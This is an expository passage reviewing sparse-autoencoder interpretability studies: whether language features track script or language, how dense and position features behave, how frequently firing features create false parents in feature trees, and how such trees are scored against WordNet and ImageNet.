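The main Arabic feature in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which are different languages written in the same script. The feature therefore seems to follow script, but separating the effect of script from that of language requires comparing the same sentences in two scripts.

Two groups of experiments from 2026 compared features across two scripts of the same language, and their results seem to conflict at first. Changing the script replaced most of the features under study in one group, but most stayed the same in the other.

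### Features associated with a language

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, devised a way to find SAE features that fire mainly in one language. For each feature *i*, they measure the share of tokens $p_{i,k}$ on which it fires in each language *k*. They then scale these shares so that they add up to one, and compute the entropy of the result:

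$$q_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k}}{\sum_m p_{i,m}}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_k q_{i,k} \ln q_{i,k}$$

A feature that fires in only one language has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often in eleven languages has an entropy of ln 11, or 2.40. If a feature fires equally often in Hindi and Marathi and nowhere else, its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. Hindi and Marathi share the Devanagari script, but entropy alone can't show whether the feature detects the script or something else the two languages have in common.

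A feature must also fire on more than 10% of the tokens in a language and in at least 98% of the sample texts. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small multilingual model from Meta, 540 of about two million features met these conditions for exactly one of 15 languages. Most were in the middle and later layers. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features for one language, the model generally became worse at predicting text in that language, while its predictions in the other languages were affected much less.

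These conditions exclude most features for particular concepts, because few concepts appear in 98% of texts. The strongest examples of some remaining features still misleadingly suggest a particular concept. Two Korean features respond most strongly to text about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but each must also fire on more than a tenth of Korean tokens.

### Native script and Latin letters

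In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether such features depend on the language or its script. They examined both SAE features and individual neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations of the same sentences into many languages.

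A program romanized the sentences in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Chinese, which means that it rewrote them in Latin letters. One version kept diacritics, such as the bar in "ā", and another removed them. The researchers then selected the language-associated features for each version separately and compared the sets using Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of features in both sets}}{\text{number of features in at least one set}}$$

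Two sets of ten features that share five have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33, so a fairly low score can still mean that many features match.

For most languages, the similarity between native and romanized text was below 0.3. Verma and colleagues report an overall similarity of about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. If the feature sets for native and romanized text are equal in size, they share about 20% of their features in the 1B model and 40% in the 8B model. Romanized text shared almost no language-associated features with English, although both use Latin letters. Even the two romanized versions shared relatively few features with each other.

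Shuffling the words in each sentence had a much smaller effect, and the original and shuffled text had a similarity of about 0.60. The features therefore depend far more on how words are written than on their order. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between SAE features for native and romanized text stayed low in every layer, while in Gemma 2 2B it rose somewhat in the middle layers.

Verma and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these distinctions, but only with neurons. In Llama 3 8B, they took the neurons associated with Hindi only in its native script and replaced their activations with average values from English text. The model's perplexity on Hindi, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose to almost eight times its normal level. Doing the same to neurons associated with Hindi in both scripts raised perplexity by only 6%.

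### Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin

People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and simple rules convert one into the other without losing any information. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used this to change the script while keeping everything else the same. The study used 30 groups of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Every sentence appeared in English and in both Serbian scripts.

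Karne did not select features by language. Instead, the study counted every SAE feature that was active on the last token of a sentence, in three or four layers of each of five Gemma 3 models. These are the average similarities:

| Pair of sentences | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, different scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
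| Unrelated Serbian sentences, same script | 0.31 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

Changing the script altered the features slightly less than paraphrasing did. This average hides a difference between small and large models, however:

| Pair of Serbian sentences | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
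| Paraphrase, both in Latin | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, both in Cyrillic | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Unrelated, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, changing the script had a larger effect than paraphrasing. In the models with at least 4 billion parameters, paraphrasing had the larger effect. The smallest model also separated meanings poorly, since even unrelated sentences in different scripts had a similarity of 0.42.

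*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) repeated the comparison with 300 FLORES+ sentences and every layer of Gemma 3 27B. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected any errors. The average similarity was 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts, 0.63 between English sentences and their paraphrases, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian versions of the same sentence, both in Cyrillic. Changing only the language therefore altered more features than changing only the script.

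In one middle layer, about 22 features were active per text. With a similarity of 0.73, roughly 19 of these would be the same in both Serbian scripts, and each script would have about three of its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was lower, at 0.48, but changing the script still had the smallest effect of any change Karne tested.

The overlap between scripts stayed high through most of Gemma 3 27B and then fell sharply near the output. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where scripts become easy to tell apart mainly in the later layers. One possible reason is that the later layers have to choose the next token, which depends on the script. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B settles on a particular output language other than English at around layer 24 of 34. Karne is cautious about the late fall in overlap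 and leaves its cause to future work.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that people write Serbian in both scripts, whereas Hindi or Korean romanized by a program is rare in training data. The romanization experiment therefore changes how natural the text is as well as its script.

Verma and colleagues tried to rule this out by having the models translate native and romanized text into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which compares them with reference translations and gives higher scores to closer matches. Llama 3 8B had these scores:

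| Language | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Romanized Russian is the best evidence for their view. The model translates it almost as well as Cyrillic, yet the two share few language-associated features. The model seems to understand little romanized Japanese or Korean, so unfamiliarity could explain much of the difference in features there. Verma and colleagues' conclusion that the models understand romanized text is therefore too broad.

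Romanization can also remove information, for example when Chinese characters with the same pronunciation become the same string of letters. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) measured the effect by training separate models on native and romanized text. Romanization lowered average performance on language tasks by only 0.5% or 1.3%, depending on the conversion program. Performance on Chinese fell by 2.1% even with the better program. These models represent text but do not generate it, and the study did not examine SAE features. Still, the small losses suggest that, for most languages, a model's unfamiliarity with romanized text matters more than the missing information.

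How each study selects features probably matters more than either of these. Verma and colleagues look for features that distinguish languages and fire throughout a text. A feature for musical instruments would not qualify, because most sentences don't mention any. Karne's comparison includes such features, which are the most likely to respond to the same meaning in either script.

Karne also measures features only on the last token. In most sentences this is a full stop, which is the same token in both scripts. A feature for Cyrillic letters could fire on every word and still be inactive there. The shared full stop can't explain the whole result, since unrelated sentences usually end with one too and their features overlap much less. But it may make the scripts look more alike than they would in the middle of a sentence. When Karne averages over all tokens, changing the script still has the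 smallest effect, but the figures vary erratically between layers and are not clearly different from the baselines.

Both results can therefore be right. If about 19 of 22 active features respond to the meaning or structure of a Serbian sentence and three respond to its script, Karne's method will mostly count the 19. Verma and colleagues' method will mostly select features like the other three, because those fire throughout the text. Neither study tested this directly. It could be tested by applying the entropy criterion to Serbian in both scripts, or by comparing last-token features for native and romanized Hindi.

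Tokenization is a weaker explanation because it changes with the script in both experiments. Words in the two Serbian scripts have different tokens, yet most of the features match. In the larger study, sentences averaged 45 tokens in Cyrillic and 39.5 in Latin, and this difference in length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in feature overlap. The study's check did not test the effect of which tokens were used, only how many.

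Token counts could have a larger effect on the entropy method, because it requires a feature to fire on at least 10% of tokens. If a feature fires once every four words and each word takes two tokens, it fires on 12.5% of tokens and passes. If romanization increases this to three tokens per word, the feature fires on only 8.3% and fails, even though it responds to the same words.

### Whether labels hold in both scripts

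Neuronpedia uses a language model to label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. If these texts are mostly in English, the label may not describe how the feature behaves in other languages or scripts. Karne tested this in four layers of Gemma 3 27B.

The test began with features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content, such as "musical instruments". Karne then checked whether each feature also fired on other versions of the same sentence. The table shows how often it did not:

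| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate / Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

The labels were usually accurate in both scripts, but less reliably in Cyrillic, and the gap grew in later layers. For example, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Conversely, a feature labeled "diseases and conditions" fired on every version of a sentence about infectious diseases except the one in Serbian Latin, and a reader could not predict either failure from the labels.

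Karne suggests that features work less well on forms of text that are rarer in training. Serbian accounts for 0.2% to 0.27% of web pages in one large collection, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian. By one estimate, about 70% of Serbian text is in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic, although Karne's earlier paper described the two scripts as almost equally common. These figures come from the web in general, so they are only indirect evidence about Gemma's training data.

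Some of the misses reflect labels that were too narrow. Karne examined 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other cases, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for some reason that its label did not cover. This makes the individual miss rates hard to interpret, but the difference between the scripts remains because Karne tested the same features and sentences in both.

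### Concepts above scripts, or scripts above concepts

A feature tree could represent a split by script in two ways. A feature for musical instruments could have two children, one for instruments in Cyrillic text and one for instruments in Latin text. Or a feature for Cyrillic text could have children for instruments, athletes and diseases in Cyrillic text. As with "the" in mathematics, the same narrow features, such as instruments in Cyrillic text, could fit either tree.

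Both trees need features that respond to one concept in one script, and none of these studies clearly identifies such a feature. Andrylie and colleagues found the closest candidates, a Hindi feature for "Pakistan" and a Thai feature for "Thailand". But these features had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens in their language, so they can't respond only to those words. They were also selected by language, so they don't show what would happen if the same language were written in a different script.

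The Serbian results better fit a compositional code, in which one feature represents the concept and another represents the script. Changing the script would replace only the script feature, and the concept feature would stay active. Activation coverage would not link the concept and script features, because each fires in many places where the other does not.

Karne's comparison of dictionary sizes gives some further evidence against a split by script. If larger SAEs divided concept features into Cyrillic and Latin versions, the overlap between the scripts should fall more than the overlap between paraphrases. All the overlaps fell by similar amounts when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 262,144 features. Larger SAEs may therefore divide features more finely in general, but they don't seem especially likely to divide them by script.

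Script-specific child features might explain some of the missed Cyrillic sentences. When the "Olympic athletes" feature does not fire, a feature for athletes in Cyrillic text might fire instead, or a more general feature for sport might. Karne did not check which features fired on those sentences. A tree built from activation coverage could miss a Cyrillic child even if one existed. At layer 53, the original features fired on only about 65% of the Cyrillic sentences, so their coverage of such a child could easily fall below a threshold of 0.9.

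Researchers have observed the upper level of the second tree more directly. The Arabic feature in the one-layer model responds to a script across several languages, and many of the features that Verma and colleagues found depend on how a language is written. But the researchers did not look for narrower concept features beneath these, so their results don't establish a hierarchy of concepts under each script.

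## Features that track position in the text

A feature for Cyrillic text can fire on most words of a passage, whatever they mean. Other features fire just as widely but depend on where a token stands in the text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, inspected the most frequently firing features of SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The SAEs differed in size and training, but the top three features were always the same:

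| Feature | Share of tokens on which it fires | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Late position | about 40% | Fires more strongly towards the end of the text |
| Early position | about 35% | Fires more strongly towards the start, but not on the first token |
| First token | about 30% | Has a large value only on the first token |

The texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens were only 1.6% of all tokens. About 95% of the first-token feature's firings must therefore be on other tokens. The firings on first tokens cluster between 14.6 and 14.8. The others are much weaker and follow no visible pattern. Gao and colleagues conjecture that these weaker firings are interference from directions that overlap slightly with the first-token direction.

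An attention head's weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is useful, and the head often puts much of that weight on the first token. In most layers of GPT-2 Small, the activation vector at the first token is more than ten times as long as at other positions.

### Frequently firing features in Gemma 2 2B

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a dense feature as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens. Because SAEs are supposed to be sparse, some researchers had suspected that dense features were a side effect of training. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed everything along the directions of an SAE's dense features from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left.

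The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training didn't remove dense features, since their number levelled off early.

Dense features therefore respond to something in the model, but each one may blend several underlying directions, because dense features fire together so often that an SAE can mix those directions and still reconstruct the activations well. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about position features, because many of the dense features in layer 25 have functions other than tracking position.

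Sun and colleagues looked for position features among dense features, using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They measured how far each activation vector pointed along a dense feature's direction and compared this with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text. They counted a feature as a position feature if its rank correlation with one of these distances was stronger than 0.4, positive or negative. This standard is fairly loose, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in the ranks.

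Features that track the start of the text appeared throughout the model, while those for sentences and paragraphs were mostly in the first ten layers. In layer 5, feature 4341 fires at the beginnings of sentences and feature 8680 at the beginnings of paragraphs. Feature 8680 did not respond to extra newlines that the researchers inserted as formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. Sentence and paragraph features are often hard to tell apart, partly because full stops and newlines tend to occur together. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model needs this information for predictions such as when a sentence will end, but they did not test this by ablating the position features.

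The dense features in the middle layers often follow the current topic of a passage. Many in the last layer affect the first letter of the next token, and some of these appear to have split by spelling. One fires on 14% of tokens and affects tokens that begin with C. Another fires on only 0.6% and affects tokens that begin with "Cu", such as "Cur". Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, possibly driven by how common each letter sequence is, though both features come from the same SAE.

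Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. Gao and colleagues also saw such pairs, but conjectured that they were a training failure in which the rarer feature cancels spurious firings of the other. If Sun and colleagues are right, a tree could show two separate branches for a single scale in the model.

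### Whether position features become narrower

Position has many possible values, so a larger SAE could keep dividing it into shorter ranges. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied a simple version of this problem by training SAEs on points around a circle. When the SAEs had more features, each feature fired on a shorter arc, and the loss fell slightly.

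A short calculation shows why. Suppose two neighbouring features have directions separated by an angle θ. To reconstruct a point of length one halfway between them, both must fire, with a total activation of

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\theta/2)}$$

With four evenly spaced features, this total is 1.41. It falls to 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. The sparsity penalty therefore favors narrower features, but the benefit shrinks as features are added.

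Even small gains can matter if the quantity is common. Michaud and colleagues write the total loss as

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is how often quantity *i* is present, $n_i$ is the number of SAE features assigned to it, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains. Every token has a position, so $p_i$ would be 1 for position, and a slight improvement there could outweigh a whole new feature for a rare concept. In one simulation, a single common quantity took up so many features that an SAE with 100 million of them discovered only 3 million distinct things.

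This didn't happen in all of their experiments. When the points also varied in distance from the centre of the circle, extra features soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to a real model.

Chughtai and Lau examined position features in GPT-2 Small in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (2024), an informal study. About 50 of their SAE's 24,576 features tracked position in texts of 128 tokens. The first few positions each had one or more features of their own, while later positions shared features that each covered a range. The model's vectors for neighbouring positions are very similar, especially later in the text, so separate features would add little there. Chughtai and Lau predicted that the number of position features would change in a regular way with dictionary size, but they studied only one SAE.

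The best evidence on dictionary size comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model must track the number of characters since the last newline. The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with 10 million features. Ten of these tracked the character count. For example, one fired between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges grew wider further along the line.

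The model uses the character count to decide whether to break the line. The average activations for different character counts lie almost entirely within six dimensions. Ablating these dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a newline. Substituting a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

Crosscoders of different sizes learned position features with very similar ranges, so a larger dictionary did not divide the line into shorter ranges. But Gurnee and colleagues found three features for the same range, from about 20 to 45 characters. One fires in lines of any width, another fires more in long lines, and the third fires more near the end of the line. They regard this as feature splitting. This is the most direct evidence that a position feature can split, but it is a single example, and the features split by the layout of the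 text instead of into narrower ranges.

SAEs may divide other quantities less neatly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied how SAEs represent continuous concepts such as age and temperature. Features covered some parts of a concept's range more finely than necessary and other parts redundantly. SAEs could plausibly split text position more finely too, but the paper did not test this.

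### Whether content features split by position

A feature for "bank" would split by position if it became two features, one for "bank" early in a text and one for "bank" later on. None of these studies reports a content feature splitting this way.

At layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, there is a good reason not to expect one. The activation there is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Chughtai and Lau therefore proposed that each feature's activation has the form

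$$f_i(x_{\text{tok}} + x_{\text{pos}}) = g_i(x_{\text{tok}}) + h_i(x_{\text{pos}})$$

with either $g_i$ or $h_i$ always zero. In other words, a feature should depend on the token or on the position, but not on both. This was almost entirely true within the 128 tokens used for training. Beyond that length, some token features misfired. A feature for arrows such as "->" also fired on "leep", for instance. This is a failure on unfamiliar input and not a split.

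Chughtai and Lau expected later layers to mix position with content, because attention combines the two. *Dataset sensitivity in feature matching*, an online post about GPT-2 Small, gives a hint of this. The average activation of SAE features rose and fell along the text, and zeroing or shuffling the position vectors removed the pattern. But this was an average over all features, so the pattern could have come from position features alone rather than from content features that depend on position.

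### How frequent firing creates false parents

Dense features cause a separate problem for anyone who builds a tree with activation coverage. If two features fire independently, coverage simply equals the parent's firing rate:

$$P(f_p > 0 \mid f_c > 0) = P(f_p > 0)$$

Suppose a narrow feature fires on 1,000 tokens. A feature that fires on 95% of all tokens will cover about 950 of them by chance, which is enough to make it the parent at a threshold of 0.9. It would become the parent of almost every other feature. A feature that fires on 20% of tokens would cover only about 200, which is far below the threshold.

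Chance matters more when the narrow feature is rare in the sample. The table shows how often an unrelated pair would pass the threshold:

| Parent's firing rate | Child fires 3 times | Child fires 20 times | Child fires 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | almost never | almost never |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.002% | almost never |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | almost always |

If 5,000 features each fired three times, a feature with a 20% firing rate would gain about 40 children by chance. Requiring a minimum number of firings, such as the 20 that Grandien and colleagues used, removes nearly all of these chance children, but it doesn't help much when the parent fires almost everywhere. Their limit on the number of children would exclude such a parent, although it could also exclude a feature that really is very general.

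Cao and colleagues describe a false parent that chance can't fully explain. In one of their SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, feature 3098 fires on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning. Its direction is close to the direction in which the model's activations vary most. Most of the narrower features with a clear meaning had perfect coverage under it. For the ten with the highest coverage, Cao and colleagues trained probes to find the direction of each feature's concept. Feature 3098 matched these directions poorly, ranking only within the top 20,000 of about 24,600 features.

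Cao and colleagues attribute the perfect coverage to how often feature 3098 fires, but a 20% firing rate alone would produce coverage of only about 0.2. Feature 3098 and its children must usually fire on the same tokens for some other reason. Feature 3098 may fire on a broad class of tokens, such as nouns, that includes most of its children's tokens. The SAE's design may also contribute, because a child can fire only when its assigned parent does, which guarantees perfect coverage for those pairs.

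A larger dictionary may not remove features that track position. Sun and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, and changing the dictionary size or the number of active features neither removed them nor produced many more.

Dividing coverage by the parent's firing rate shows how far a link exceeds chance. The result is about 1 for an unrelated parent that fires on 95% of tokens, and 5 for feature 3098 if its coverage is perfect. A parent that fires on 0.5% of tokens and covers 95% of a child's firings would score 190. This correction reveals chance links, but a high score doesn't prove that two features are related in meaning.

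Counting only the first-token feature's large values would cut its firing rate from 30% to about 1.6%, and its chance coverage of other features would drop with it. But taking strength into account isn't always better. When Cao and colleagues compared four versions of masked cosine similarity on their own SAEs, the best one treated all firings equally. Their SAEs may favour that version because they already force many child features to fire only when their parents do.

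### False parents and real splits

In the base64 example, a broader feature split into narrower ones that replaced it. When a dense feature becomes a false parent, no feature has split, because the children did not replace it. They may have nothing in common except that the dense feature happens to fire where they do.

A position feature can be linked to a word feature by more than chance without the link being a split by position. Suppose a sentence-start feature fires on 12% of tokens and on 930 of the 1,000 tokens where a feature for "However" fires. The coverage of 0.93 is nearly eight times the 0.12 expected by chance, and more data wouldn't remove the link, because "However" often opens a sentence in English. The link would be a split by position only if the SAE had another feature for the same word in mid-sentence. Even then, it could be a split by letter case, because the word is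 capitalized at the start of a sentence and usually lowercase elsewhere.

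## How feature trees are scored against WordNet, and why these splits lose

A link can have high activation coverage even if the two features have unrelated meanings, so some researchers use WordNet as an outside check. They can start with a WordNet family, such as fruit and its children apple, banana and pear, and look for signs of it in an SAE, or they can take each link in a feature tree and look it up in WordNet.

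The same SAE can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose its dictionary represents every kind of fruit perfectly but also has a hundred features for "the". The test that starts from WordNet's families leaves those hundred features out, while the test that starts from the feature tree includes their links, none of which are in WordNet.

Nobody appears to have published a link-by-link WordNet score for an SAE feature tree from a language model. The claim that such trees score badly is therefore an inference from how the score works and from related tests of language and image models.

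### Starting from WordNet's families

The most detailed test that starts from WordNet is *HiPACE*, which used Pythia-160m and public SAEs with 32,768 features. It begins with a theory of when an SAE should represent a whole family with one shared feature. Each child's direction is the parent direction *v* plus a part of its own:

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i$$

Here *v* and all the $r_i$ have length one and are at right angles to one another, and α sets how much the children differ. Suppose *k* children are present at once. An SAE with a feature for each child can reconstruct the input perfectly, but it pays a penalty of λ for every active feature, or λ*k* in total. An SAE with only a parent feature pays λ once but loses the children's own parts, which adds a squared error of α²*k*. The parent feature is cheaper if λ is at least

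$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For example, let α² be 0.25 and λ be 0.4. With two children present, the threshold is 0.5, and separate features have a lower loss (0.8) than the shared feature (0.9). With four children present, the threshold falls to 0.33, and the shared feature has a lower loss (1.4) than separate features (1.6).

In all 30 simulated settings, the observed threshold was within 6% of the predicted one. This is a weak test, because the simulations compared the same two quantities as the theory. SAEs trained on simulated data switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

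Applying the theory to a language model is harder because a token is rarely about an apple and a banana at once, and the shared feature never has a lower penalty when only one child is present. *HiPACE* replaces *k* with *K*, the number of children in the WordNet family, and acknowledges that this substitution doesn't follow from the theory.

For each family *F*, the researchers then measured the gap between parent and children:

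$$\mathrm{gap}(F) = s_{\text{parent}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{\text{child},j}$$

Each score *s* measures how well the SAE's feature directions match a direction computed from the model's activations, either for the family as a whole or for one child. A family with a high threshold should depend less on a shared parent feature, so the gap should shrink as the threshold rises. The researchers chose their measures on 50 families, fixed them, and then tested them on new ones. These are the correlations between gap and threshold, after controlling for family size:

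| | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Families used to choose the measure | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| New families | −0.605 | −0.914 |
| Number of new families | 75 | 41 |

The results on new families are good evidence that the pattern wasn't an accident of the first 50. But the family direction had to be defined as the average of the children's activations in layer 6, and as the direction in which those activations vary most in layer 11. The pattern was weaker in layer 9 and absent in layer 3.

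The researchers also replaced each family's children with children from other families and repeated the analysis 500 times. No random version matched either of the two main correlations, so the pattern depends on WordNet's groupings and not just on group size. However, random groups may differ less from one another in how spread out their members are, which would weaken the correlation whatever the SAE had learned.

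For non-semantic splits, the most important gap is a missing control for spelling. Words that WordNet puts in the same family sometimes look alike, such as "million", "billion" and "trillion", or "Monday" and "Tuesday". Swapping in random children removes both the shared meaning and the shared spelling, so the comparison can't show which one the SAE picked up. *HiPACE* lists spelling similarity, word frequency and depth in WordNet among the things a better random comparison would have to match.

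### The preregistered test

Before developing the gap measure, the researchers preregistered a simpler test, fixing its method and pass mark in advance. For each word in a family, they found the SAE feature that fired most strongly. They then calculated the share of words that had the family's most common top feature. A high share would suggest that one feature stood for the whole family.

The theory predicted a negative correlation between this share and the threshold, and the pass mark was −0.6. The actual correlation was +0.41.

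Family size explains much of this. If each of the *K* words in a family has a different top feature, the most common feature still has a share of 1/*K*, which is 25% for a family of four and 10% for a family of ten. The estimated threshold contains the factor *K*/(*K* − 1), which is also larger for small families: 1.33 for a family of four and 1.11 for a family of ten. Small families thus tend to score high on both measures, even if no feature represents any family. Controlling for size reduced the correlation to +0.14, but the prediction was a negative correlation. A repeat on the larger Pythia-410m also failed, with a correlation of +0.49.

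The failure matters for trees because the preregistered test, like activation coverage, used which features fire, while the successful measure used directions. An SAE can have directions that reflect a WordNet family without having one feature that fires on all the family's members. A tree built from coverage would then miss the family.

Even the directions may not distinguish parents from children. Adding a family's parent direction to the model's activations raised its preference for the parent category by the same amount as adding a child direction.

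### WordNet categories in a model's output weights

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) also started from WordNet in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Instead of SAE features, they studied the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small Google model, uses to score each possible next token. For each synset, they collected every word below it in the hierarchy, so "dog" counted towards both "mammal" and "animal". This gave 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets with at least 50 words each in the model's vocabulary.

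They estimated a direction for each synset from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. For nouns, the remaining words scored close to 1 along the direction on average, as the theory predicts, and random words scored close to 0. They also found that the difference between a child's vector and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. On this account, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a separate component.

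*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online post, disputes the significance of the right angles. It reports the same geometry for categories made of random, unrelated objects, and even for vectors from an untrained model. The post argues that almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with 2,048 dimensions, where the cosine similarity of random vectors is typically about 0.02. Park and colleagues have a partial answer. The right angles disappeared when they shuffled the vectors among the words and estimated each synset from a separate random sample of its words. The test on unseen words also failed with shuffled vectors, so at least that result depends on what the words mean or on something correlated with meaning.

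Spelling could be part of that. The post notes that "king" and "queen" differ in first letter as well as sex, so a direction computed from such pairs may not represent a single concept. This is less of a problem for a synset with hundreds of words than for a single pair.

This method can't detect a split by letter case, because Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses, and capitalized and lowercase versions to each word list. If the model had separate directions for "Dog" and "dog", the estimate would average them. That makes sense for a study of meaning, but before the comparison with WordNet begins, it removes the kind of difference that separates the two L features.

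### Starting from image features

Research on image models comes closer to testing features against WordNet. Each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, is a WordNet synset, so a researcher can list the classes that activate a feature and check whether they form a natural group in WordNet.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on each of its 40 layers. For each feature, they found the lowest common hypernym, the most specific synset that includes all the classes on which the feature fires. They then calculated what they call ontological coverage, which is different from activation coverage:

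$$\text{ontological coverage} = \frac{\text{classes that activate the feature}}{\text{all ImageNet classes under their lowest common hypernym}}$$

One feature in layer 24 fired on seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies that ImageNet has 59 classes of bird. A feature that fired on all 59 would have a coverage of 1.

A second measure, height, shows how general a feature is by averaging the number of steps from its classes up to their lowest common hypernym. The researchers use both measures because they acknowledge two flaws in coverage. A feature that fires on only one class automatically has a coverage of 1, and a single stray class can sharply lower the score of an otherwise coherent feature. If the feature for all 59 birds also fired on airliners, the lowest common hypernym would have to include both animals and machines, which make up nearly all of ImageNet, and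 coverage would fall from 1 to about 0.06.

Such strays do occur. Grandien and colleagues found a bird feature in CLIP with angels among its children, probably because of their wings.

In layer 24 of DINOv2, most features fired either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. Layer 36 had 90 features that fired on several classes and had a coverage of 1, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, by largely the same researchers, gives counts for all 40 layers:

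| | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 479 | 593 | 491,520 |
| Random directions | 6 | 6 | 491,520 |
| Model's own neurons | 0 | 0 | 61,440 |

SAE features match WordNet categories far more often than random directions do, but only about 0.1% of all features match. This share understates how well the active features match, because SAE features in the early layers hardly fire. The study doesn't show what the features with low coverage respond to. Some may be noise, while others may follow a colour, background or camera angle that appears across WordNet categories.

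Both studies check whether WordNet has a category that matches each feature, but they don't test a tree, because they don't check whether WordNet has a link that matches each pair of features. Every ImageNet class already has a place in WordNet, so the studies also avoid a problem that any test on text would face.

### Scoring a tree without WordNet

Grandien and colleagues did build trees from image models, but they judged them without an answer key. They set out seven requirements and a way to measure each one:

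| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar the images that activate a feature are |
| Hierarchical abstractness | How often a child's images are more alike than its parent's |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the children of one parent are |
| Activation implication | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent fires at least as strongly as the child when both fire |
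| Frequent refinement | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent and its strongest child rise and fall together |

Activation implication is the same as activation coverage. The last four requirements concern only when and how strongly features fire, so a split by spelling could meet all four. Hierarchical abstractness and sibling similarity do depend on content, but they rely on an image model to determine which pictures are alike.

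The graphs differed greatly between types of SAE. These are the averages for CLIP:

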